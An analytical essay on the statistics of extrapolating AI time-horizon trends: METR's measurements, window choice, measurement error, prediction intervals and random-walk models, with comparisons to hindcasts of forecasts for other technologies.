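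The early trend was unusually flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came mostly from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but adds that the test text is small, as OpenAI admits.

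gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have treated a one-time recovery as the default explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, then combined two years of research, and the company could quickly make use of computing power it had already built up. If so, neither slope is a good guide to the future, because the old one reflects a stall and the new one reflects catching up. The average decline since 2022, roughly 0.045 a year, would be more informative.

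Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some support to this view. Techkoll reports that METR interprets the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different test texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

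Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss barely changes. A forecaster therefore can't apply the sevenfold figure to time horizons.

### An earlier forecast from a six-year window

OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The series ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, and computation grew more than 300,000-fold over that period.

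Estimates that cover longer periods show slower growth. O'Neill and colleagues give a doubling time of five to six months for frontier models between 2010 and 2024. *METR Time Horizons* cites research that found computation growing three- to fourfold a year, which is a doubling time of six to seven and a half months. In six years, a quantity grows about 2.4 million-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 8,700-fold if it doubles every 5.5 months. Extending the 2018 rate for six years would therefore have overestimated training computation by a factor of about 270, even though the original trend spanned some 18 doublings.

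An even longer history would also have been misleading. OpenAI later added data from the decades before 2012, when computation doubled only about every two years. A forecast made in 2012 from those data would have missed the faster growth that was just starting.

### Recent windows and long windows

The main reason to use a recent window is that older models may reflect a rate that no longer applies. The long-run trend, extended from o3's horizon to November 2026, gives a horizon of about 13 hours, while the 143-day doubling time from 2024 models gives about 31 hours. METR measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at around 40 hours, on a newer task suite. The forecast from the recent window was closer, despite using so few models.

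Whether to drop the older half of the data depends on how much the growth rate has changed. Suppose 16 models are released three months apart, with the same scatter as in the six-model example, and the growth rate changes halfway through. A line fitted to all 16 gives the average of the two rates, so it misses the current rate by half the change. A line fitted to the last eight avoids this bias, but its standard error is almost three times as large. Counting both kinds of error, the shorter window is better only if the rate changed by more than about 0.76 doublings a year, for example if the doubling time fell from seven months to less than 4.8.

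A lasting fall from seven months to four would meet this threshold. But the calculation assumes a permanent change, and the strongest argument for long windows is that the recent speed-up may be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* attributes it to developers rapidly increasing the computation used for reinforcement learning until it was about as much as for pretraining. After that, computation for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than total computation. The post estimates that, if the speed-up ended soon, it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

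A one-time jump distorts short windows the most. If horizons doubled every seven months except for a sudden fourfold jump in the middle of the window, a line fitted to two years of evenly spaced models would give a doubling time of 3.7 months, and one fitted to six years would give 5.4 months. The two-year line could fit its data very well and still forecast the following year badly.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicted a slowdown, probably in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning grew to a sizable share of compute spending. One commenter saw signs that it had already begun, because horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their older slope after o3. METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown in the 50% horizon, though one is still possible in 2027.

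## When the data points are themselves uncertain

The trend regression treats each model's horizon as a single exact number, but METR estimates it from a limited set of tasks, human times that are often educated guesses, and an assumed success curve. An error in one model's horizon may make that model stand out from the line, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor, or by a factor that grows steadily over the series, leaves the residuals unchanged.

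### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a model's horizon and d its release date, counted in days from the first model. Suppose the measurement is off by an amount that depends on the date:

measured y = true y + c + g × d + noise

Least squares adds c to the intercept and g to the slope, so only the noise affects the residuals. If c is 1 and g is zero, every measured horizon is twice the true one, but the doubling time is correct. If g is not zero, the doubling time is wrong too.

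Real errors rarely follow a straight line. If ε is the error in each model's logarithm, the fitted slope is off by

Σ(d − d̄)ε / Σ(d − d̄)²

Errors in the first and last data points, which have the most leverage, therefore change the line's slope most. The table shows how correcting four hypothetical errors would change the six-model example.

| Error in the measured horizons | Corrected doubling time | Corrected date for a one-month horizon | Residuals after correction |
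|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 days | October 2027 | – |
| All twice too high | 137 days | February 2028 | Unchanged |
| GPT-5 alone twice too high | 144 days | January 2028 | Changed |
| None for the first model, growing steadily to twice too high for the last | 159 days | July 2028 | Unchanged |

A shift delays every crossing date by the same amount, one doubling time for each factor of two. A tilt causes a larger error the further the forecast extends. In the last row, the uncorrected line is too high by a factor of two in November 2025 and by a factor of almost four by July 2028.

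### How a new task suite changed the slope

METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, is the best available test of how much the measurements affect the results. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, about half of them by using a new figure for how long they take a human. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

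In the six-model example, the revision steepened the fitted line but barely shifted its average level. The average logarithm of the horizons fell by only a tenth of a doubling, while the doubling time fell from 172 days to 137. Nearly three-quarters of the change in slope came from the two GPT-4 models, whose horizons fell by about two minutes and five minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by 76 minutes but accounted for only about a sixth of the change.

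The residuals of the older measurements did not indicate how much the estimated doubling time would change with the new ones. The 95% interval calculated from those residuals is 142 to 217 days, which excludes the 137 days estimated from the new measurements. The older measurements also fit a line more closely, with an R² of 0.98 and a typical error of a factor of 1.3, compared with 0.96 and 1.6 for the new ones, even though METR considers the new suite an improvement.

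Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR couldn't easily retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it kept their old horizons. The GPT-4 models are also close to the average release date of the longer series, so lowering their horizons makes the trend more curved but has little effect on the slope of the fitted line. The same correction can change the slope of a short series substantially while barely affecting that of a long one.

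At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the agents from its own Vivaria to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. On the old tasks, the switch to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance variation between runs. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, the two gave nearly the same horizon for each model, so the change in tasks probably explains most of the revision.

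### Noise in the human times

The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and uses estimates for the rest. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but this isn't possible for tasks that have only an estimate.

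Random errors like these don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated its length. An AI model that completes such tasks gets credit for more human work than they actually require. This inflates the horizons of the newest models but barely affects those of older models, which fail these tasks anyway.

METR tried two corrections. It first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%. Then it used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

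1. Add artificial noise to the human times and recalculate the horizons.
2. Repeat this with different amounts of noise to see how the horizons change.
3. Extend that relationship back to the point where the times would contain no noise.

SIMEX reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. It made no substantial difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise makes the recent trend look steeper than it is. The size of the correction is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain increased Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and METR can't rule out a true correction between 0% and 60%.

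Other problems with the human times mostly raise or lower the whole trend without changing its slope much. METR's averages leave out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest of the six example models and the largest to the newest, the doubling time would fall only from 137 days to about 133.

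In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

METR may have had stronger engineers work on the harder tasks, which could bias the slope of the trend line. If so, those tasks took less time than they would have taken the engineers who did the easier ones, so the newest models' time horizons are underestimated and the true doubling time is shorter than the estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the necessary data.

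This kind of tilt appeared when METR's researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. They used engineers' estimates of how long the problems take humans and got a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days from 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimates were especially low for the easiest problems, compared with how long METR's contractors took. That made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep, although it may not explain the whole gap.

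### How the success curve affects the newest and oldest models

Horizons near the length of the suite's longest tasks also depend on performance on very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes people a few seconds, but models occasionally do. The fitting method penalizes confident mistakes severely. A failure to which the curve assigns a probability of 0.1% adds ten times as much to the penalty as one assigned 50%. Flattening the curve reduces the penalty, so the fitted curve is flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length.

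METR showed that improving a model's results can lower its estimated horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine.

The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 also flattened the curves. This raised the horizons of strong models, whose 50% points are near the long end of the suite, and tended to lower those of weak models, whose 50% points are near the short end, so the trend was too steep. The effect on the slope seems to have been small. Akimakimov recorded a doubling time of 123 days before the correction and Metavert recorded 129 days after it, although METR also added models in between.

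METR fitted about a dozen curves to Claude Opus 4.6's results, including some that allow more failures on easy tasks and some that assume no particular formula. The resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were below the official figure. Other models' horizons were less sensitive to the choice of curve.

The logistic curve with one shared steepness best predicted results on left-out task families. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, about half a doubling below the official estimate of 12 hours.

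Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates hardly change with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in a model's results can move its 50% point a long way within that range. This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, at the early end of the post-2023 series, because Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves nearly coincide with the logistic one for the strongest models. METR's revision of GPT-4 1106 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes fell entirely within the flat range, so it may reflect only a slight difference in what the model could do.

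These old horizons strongly influence the slope. In the six-model example, the doubling time would be 120 days if both GPT-4 models had horizons of 2 minutes, and 214 days if both had horizons of 15 minutes. Those are outer limits, not estimates, but no other change to the data considered so far has moved the doubling time as much.

### Too few hard tasks for the newest models

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs many tasks shorter than that horizon and many longer ones. It already had too few in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which that year's frontier models were improving, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly.

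Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six of the two- to four-hour tasks. Most of those six were cybersecurity exercises, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on such work.

Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty for a while. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. But the longest tasks in the new suite take people only about 30 hours, and METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable.

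Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that limit within weeks. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to a benchmark that is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already pass most of its tasks. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, compared with 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. If a bootstrap sample leaves out the few tasks that the model fails, it has no data on where the model's success rate falls below half, so the result depends on how the assumed curve continues beyond the longest task.

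Intervals are usually wider for the newest model, which also has high leverage. The next table adds Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, to the six-model example.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 141 days | November 2027 |
| 12 hours | 132 days | August 2027 |
| 66 hours | 116 days | March 2027 |

Moving this one measurement within its interval changes the forecast by eight months. In practice, an unusually easy set of tasks would also raise the other models' horizons, which would offset part of the tilt but not all of it, because the older models still have many harder tasks above their horizons.

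METR has since moved to a newer suite. The title of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

### Tasks on which models succeed and fail together

The success curve also has residuals, which are the differences between each model's observed success rate on each task and the rate the curve predicts. If task length explained everything except chance, these residuals would be unrelated to one another.

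In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the differences between models' predicted and actual performance are related. Groups of models did better or worse than predicted on the same tasks, and on some groups of tasks, the same models tended to beat or fall short of the prediction.

Ududec then tried a model that divides a long task into steps, all of which the AI has to get right. The chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, given success on the earlier steps. At 99% per step, an AI would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. This model removed the pattern among AI models. The pattern among tasks remained, and Ududec doesn't know whether it comes from METR's selection of tasks or from something else that the model leaves out.

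Nguyen and Fithian found a similar dependence between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent and the fitted success rates were right, an AI would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. In METR's data, this happens on 83% of tasks. Eight attempts at a task therefore provide much less information than eight independent attempts would. If the correlation between attempts were one half, eight attempts would provide less information than two independent ones.

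When a group of tasks is easier or harder for all AI models than its length suggests, the error mostly moves the fitted trend line up or down. The error changes the line's slope, and therefore the estimated doubling time, when newer models are unusually good at that group.

A few similar tasks can substantially change the latest data point. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the estimate fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the change was within 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, in which an AI has to optimize something such as the speed of a program. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers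 the scores legitimate, since the model is good at optimization in general.

METR's bootstrap treats task families as unrelated, so its intervals are too narrow if AI models have the same strengths and weaknesses across several families.

### How much sturdier the slope is

In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) argues that the rate of growth is much more reliable than any single horizon. Random noise in the human task times had little effect on its forecasts. The longest tasks are also about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. Because AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons.

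The reanalyses mostly agree on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% even when the horizons changed by a factor of more than two. Moss's Bayesian analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives 80% horizons about ten times shorter than METR's but a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Without the raw data, Moss also had to treat the human times as exact, and considers the interval too narrow for that reason. Because both analyses use the same human times, their agreement can't rule out an error in those times.

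METR's argument from the wide range of task lengths depends on the length of the series. The table shows the doubling time calculated by joining the first and last points when the first horizon is correct and the last is twice its true value.

| Series | Measured rise | How much longer the true doubling time is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to o3 | 11.7 doublings | 9% |
| GPT-4 0314 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 doublings | 18% |
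| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 doublings | 71% |

METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a twofold error is near the edge of the interval for a typical model. Such an error matters little over six years, but over nine months it can change the estimated doubling time from 113 days to 193. The recent windows that forecasters use to detect a change in the growth rate are therefore also the most exposed to measurement error.

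The METR note credits Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has systematically misjudged how long those tasks take, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The note is less cautious about the oldest models, arguing that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds because the slope is "pretty similar". On a line drawn from GPT-2 to o3, the three-second horizon gives a doubling time 23% longer than the half-second one. The effect is smaller in a fit to a dozen or more models, but GPT-2 still has a lot of leverage because it is the first in the series.

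Changing the suite partway through a series can also distort the slope. Measured horizons rose from about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, or 2.9 doublings, but the two figures come from different suites. If the newer suite gave horizons twice as long for the same model, one of those 2.9 doublings would come from the change of suite. METR can check for this by running older models on the new tasks. When it introduced the January suite, it did this for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

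## How wide the range around a forecast should be

A forecast needs a range around it even when the measurements are perfect. The easiest way to set the width is to use the scatter of past models around the fitted line. In the six-model example, a typical model misses the line by 0.66 doublings, so a rough 95% range would extend twice that, about 1.3 doublings, in each direction. But *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that several studies have found that ranges calculated from residuals like these are too narrow.

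A standard formula widens the range to account for uncertainty in the fitted line. The range can still be too narrow or too wide if future errors don't behave like past ones.

### Three intervals around one line

A 95% interval can describe the growth rate, the height of the trend line on some date, or the result of a single future model. The first two are confidence intervals, because they describe the trend. The third is a prediction interval, which is wider than the interval for the line's height on the same date because individual models scatter around the trend.

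- Growth rate: b ± t × s / √Sxx
- Height of the line on day d₀: ŷ ± t × s × √(1/n + (d₀ − d̄)²/Sxx)
- New model released on day d₀: ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (d₀ − d̄)²/Sxx)

As before, s is the residual standard error and Sxx measures the spread of the release dates. For a 95% interval from six models, the multiplier t is 2.78. In the last formula, the 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's overall height, and the final term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further d₀ is from the average date.

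Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, which is day 1,059 of the six-model example and 463 days after the average release date. On that day the line is at 8.80 doublings, or 7.4 hours. The terms under the square root are 1, 0.167 and 0.283, so the prediction interval extends 2.78 × 0.66 × √1.45 = 2.20 doublings, or a factor of 4.6, each way.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
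|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 137 days | 106–192 days |
| Height of the line on February 5, 2026 | 7.4 hours | 3.2–17 hours |
| Measured horizon of a model released that day | 7.4 hours | 1.6–34 hours |

Allowing two typical misses on either side of the forecast would have given a range of 3 to 19 hours. The actual range is wider mostly because it uses a multiplier larger than two, since six models give only a rough idea of how much models scatter.

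The prediction interval runs from 1.6 to 34 hours. It includes the 12 hours in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), but also almost any other result that people would have considered plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 5.3 hours, so a model with 1.6 hours would not have been added to a series of record-setting models. The upper limit of 34 hours is far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR could reliably measure.

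The same formula gives a range for the crossing date. The prediction interval includes 167 hours from early November 2026 to early April 2029. That is more than twice as long as the range from April 2027 to April 2028, which allows two typical misses of 90 days each on either side of the central date, October 12, 2027. The wider range extends 11 months before the central date and 18 months after it, because a line that rises more slowly than estimated takes much longer to reach the threshold.

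### When shocks persist

The formula for the prediction interval is correct only if the trend is a straight line that will continue unchanged, the scatter around it stays the same size, and each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others. The scatter has probably grown, because METR's measurements became less certain as models approached the limits of its tasks. Whether the deviations are independent depends on what causes them.

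A lucky set of test results affects only one measurement, but a better training method also affects later models because developers keep using it. If such a method raises horizons to twice the trend line's value, a forecaster who trusts the line will expect the next model to fall back to it, while one who expects the gain to last will predict that all later models will also be at twice the line's value.

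A random walk with drift describes lasting gains and losses. Farmer and Lafond write it as

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the logarithm of the measured quantity, μ is the average growth per period (the drift), and nₜ is a random shock. Each shock becomes part of the starting point for the next period. The best forecast therefore begins at the latest measurement, not at a fitted line, and adds average growth from there. That average is just the total change between the first and last measurements divided by the time between them.

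If shocks have variance σ² per year and the forecaster has T years of data, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

σ²(τ + τ²/T)

The τ term comes from new shocks adding up, and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The τ²/T term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, and equals the τ term when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. The six-model example covers 2.7 years, so for a two-year forecast the bracket is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. With 20 years of data it would be 2 + 0.2 = 2.2.

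In the example, average growth from the first model to the last gives a doubling time of 151 days. Deviations from that average, adjusted for the unequal gaps between releases, give a standard deviation (σ) of 1.4 doublings for a year's shocks. For February 5, 2026, the random walk also predicts 7.4 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 25 hours. This interval is narrower than the trend line's because shocks have only 73 days to build up after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. For longer forecasts, the random walk's interval is far wider than the trend line's. The table shows the factor by which each 95% interval extends above and below the central forecast.

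| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Trend line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 73 days | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 year | 5.8 | 22 |
| 2 years | 8.4 | 140 |

A forecast whose range spans a factor of 140 is useless. This model also barely constrains the growth rate, since its 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 77 days to more than 11 years.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the calculation treats measurement noise as a lasting change. More than 40% of the estimated variance comes from the jump between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out only 51 days apart. METR's intervals for the two models overlap (32–106 and 74–201 minutes), so much of that jump could be noise. A random walk also allows declines, which are impossible in a series of record-setters. The real process likely combines temporary noise with lasting shocks, so a forecaster would need to know how much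 of the scatter persists.

### Why residuals can't settle the question

The usual check for persistent misses is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each residual with the one before it:

DW = Σ(eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)² / Σeᵢ²

If neighboring residuals are unrelated, the result is close to 2. If they tend to be alike, the differences in the numerator are small and the result falls toward 0. If they tend to alternate in sign, it rises toward 4.

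In the six-model example, the statistic is 3.65/1.73, or 2.1, which is almost no evidence that the misses are independent. A line fitted to a few points follows them closely, so the residuals switch sign often even when the shocks persist. The table gives approximate average values of the statistic for evenly spaced models, along with the range in which standard tables place the 5% threshold. The statistic must be below the threshold for analysts to conclude that misses persist.

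| Number of models | Independent misses | Half of each miss carries over to the next | Random walk with drift | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.61–1.40 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.97–1.33 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.50–1.59 |

With six models, all three averages are well above the threshold, so the test will usually miss even a pure random walk. With a dozen, as in METR's first paper, it has some chance of detecting a random walk but will usually miss the milder case. It becomes dependable only with around 50. This fits the theoretical analysis in *Trends versus random walks time series analysis* (1988), which found the statistic valuable for telling the two processes apart in very long series.

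More formal tests don't solve the problem. Farmer and Lafond had series of 15 or 20 points for many of their technologies and considered most of them much too short to test whether shocks persist.

### Good fits to series without a trend

Wrongly assuming that misses are independent makes a fitted relationship look much more certain than it is. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 points long, and fitted a line to each pair. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a false relationship in about five pairs, but it found one in roughly 75. The calculated standard errors were too small by a factor of 5.6, so a slope would have needed to be about 11 calculated standard errors from zero, instead of two, to count as significant.

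Fitting a straight line to a random walk has the same problem. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) shows that when the random walk has no trend, the line still has an R² of about 0.44 whatever the length of the series, so collecting more data doesn't remove the false trend. The residuals vary only about 14% as much as the original data.

Time horizons have certainly grown, and the example's R² of 0.96 is far above 0.44, but a forecast can still be overconfident about the doubling time. If horizons followed a random walk with the shocks estimated above, the true standard error of the fitted line's slope would be about three times the one calculated from residuals. The estimate of 137 days would then be compatible with doubling times well outside the interval of 106 to 192 days.

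*Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) showed that fitting a line to a random walk also leaves residuals that appear to move in cycles, even though the walk has none. The period is typically 0.83 times the length of the series. For the six-model example, that would be about 820 days, and the residuals, which run positive, negative and then positive, roughly match one such cycle. The slow progress after GPT-4 and the rapid progress that followed could therefore be an accumulation of ordinary shocks rather than a real acceleration, and six residuals are too few to tell which.

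Granger and Newbold recommend analyzing changes as well as levels. In an example from Reed College's teaching chapter *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, attendance at American League baseball games rises with US output per person, with an R² of 0.94 over 47 years. But yearly changes in attendance have almost no relationship to yearly changes in output, with an R² of 0.005.

The changes in the six-model example are also much less tidy than the levels:

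| From | To | Growth (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | GPT-4 1106 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 1106 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 7.2 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 |

Short gaps exaggerate measurement noise, so the 7.2 is unreliable. Even so, this table alone gives little basis for predicting next year's growth to within a factor of two.

### Learning from other technologies

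When a series is too short to show how large its forecast errors tend to be, a forecaster can look at how similar forecasts turned out for other series. Farmer and Lafond did this with historical costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics and beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened next. Each forecast used the six most recent annual costs, which give five yearly changes, as in the six-model example. They repeated this for every possible starting year and for forecasts up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To compare technologies, they divided each error by that technology's estimated volatility.

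Squared errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of yearly changes used. With m equal to five, the average squared error should be 1.2 units after one year, 10 after five and 30 after ten. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so a ten-year forecast would miss by about five times as much as a one-year forecast.

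The errors followed this pattern, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk predicts. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by adding 63% of each year's shock to the next year's change, a figure they chose to match the observed errors. The share estimated for individual technologies averages only about 25%, which is too low to explain the errors. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that the series are too short to say whether the model is correctly specified. The evidence that errors grow with the horizon is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they are so large.

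Random walk forecasts were also more accurate on average than trend-line forecasts, particularly over short periods. Errors kept shrinking as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. This supports using long windows for AI forecasts, although the advantage would disappear if growth rates changed more often in AI than in these technologies.

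AI may be harder to forecast than most of the technologies in the study. Technologies whose costs fell faster also had more erratic yearly changes (R² = 0.87). At the growth rate in the six-model example, this relationship would imply yearly shocks of about 1.9 doublings, larger than the 1.4 estimated from the six models. The 1.9 is an extrapolation, because the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the study, fell only about half as fast as time horizons have grown. Still, it suggests that shocks larger than a doubling a year aren't absurd.

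The choice of technologies probably makes the hindcasts look somewhat too good. Farmer and Lafond judged improvement using each technology's full history, and so excluded technologies such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies would keep improving. Similarly, people extrapolate time horizons because horizons have been rising.

With enough data, the method gives usable ranges. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years. From this record, Farmer and Lafond estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, even though the price would fall by more than 80% if the trend continued.

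Checking a forecast with a second method may not reveal an error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises. The two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Extrapolating time horizons by date and again by training computation could have the same problem, since a break in AI progress could affect both forecasts.

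### METR's range for one-month tasks

Kwa and colleagues analyzed how sensitive their crossing date for one-month tasks was to different sources of noise. For each source, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and recorded when the new trend line reached 167 hours. They varied:

- which tasks the suite contained
- which attempts at each task they counted
- which AI models they included in the trend
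- how they weighted tasks and fitted the success curves
- the human times, which they multiplied by random errors of a realistic size

They also extrapolated the trend from only the seven frontier models released in 2024 and 2025. That forecast put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because it used so few models.

The main analysis gave a central date of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper says the interval ends in mid-2031 in its introduction but in mid-2030 in its discussion. An 80% interval leaves out one outcome in five. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval would be about one and a half times as wide, or about three years.

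All these variations still fit a straight line and extend it at the fitted slope, so the analysis gives a confidence interval for when the line crosses the threshold, not a prediction interval for when the first model does. It also assigns little probability to doubling times much longer than eight months. If horizons had doubled once a year after o3, they would have reached one month in October 2031, later than either end date. The newer estimate of July 2027, based on METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, is a year before the interval begins.

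Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their chart that it leaves out the two causes of most of their uncertainty: future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work. If "most" means more than half the variance, an 80% interval that included both would be at least 1.4 times as wide as the one they drew, or nearly three years. But differences between METR's tasks and real work affect what a one-month horizon would mean in practice more than they affect when METR would measure one.

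METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in a single model's horizon. But an error that shifts the whole trend up or down affects a distant crossing date much less than a change in the growth rate does.

Kwa and colleagues named three developments that could change the trend. Training models to act as agents could speed it up, though the gains might be temporary. Limits on computing power could slow it down. AI systems could also start to automate AI research, and the researchers expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours. They agreed that a long-term prediction interval may need to be very wide, but discussed these possibilities without quantifying them.

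That choice is reasonable because METR's data contain almost no information about how often such changes happen. But people who plan around the published dates are likely to remember the interval without the caption. Hindcasts such as Farmer and Lafond's partly solve this problem, since their errors include the effects of past breaks in other technologies' trends.

A forecaster can also calculate dates for several growth rates and assign each rate a probability. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026 and treats a working year as 2,000 hours.

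| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |
| 12 months | December 2028 | July 2032 |

The forecast dates for a one-month horizon are within a year and a half of each other, because only about two doublings remain, but those for a one-year horizon are four years apart. A forecaster who gives the 12-month doubling time even a one-in-ten chance has to extend a 95% range for the one-year horizon to at least July 2032.

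## Testing extrapolations on results the fit has not seen

A forecaster can test an extrapolation by fitting the curve to earlier results and comparing its predictions with later ones. Unlike residuals, these forecast errors include the effect of any change in the growth rate between the last result used in the fit and the target date.

### Rolling the forecast date forward

The simplest test is to hold out the newest model, fit the line to the others, and extend it to that model's release date. This gives only one forecast error, so forecasters usually repeat the test from several dates. They fit the line to the first few models and predict the later ones, then add the next model to the fit and predict again.

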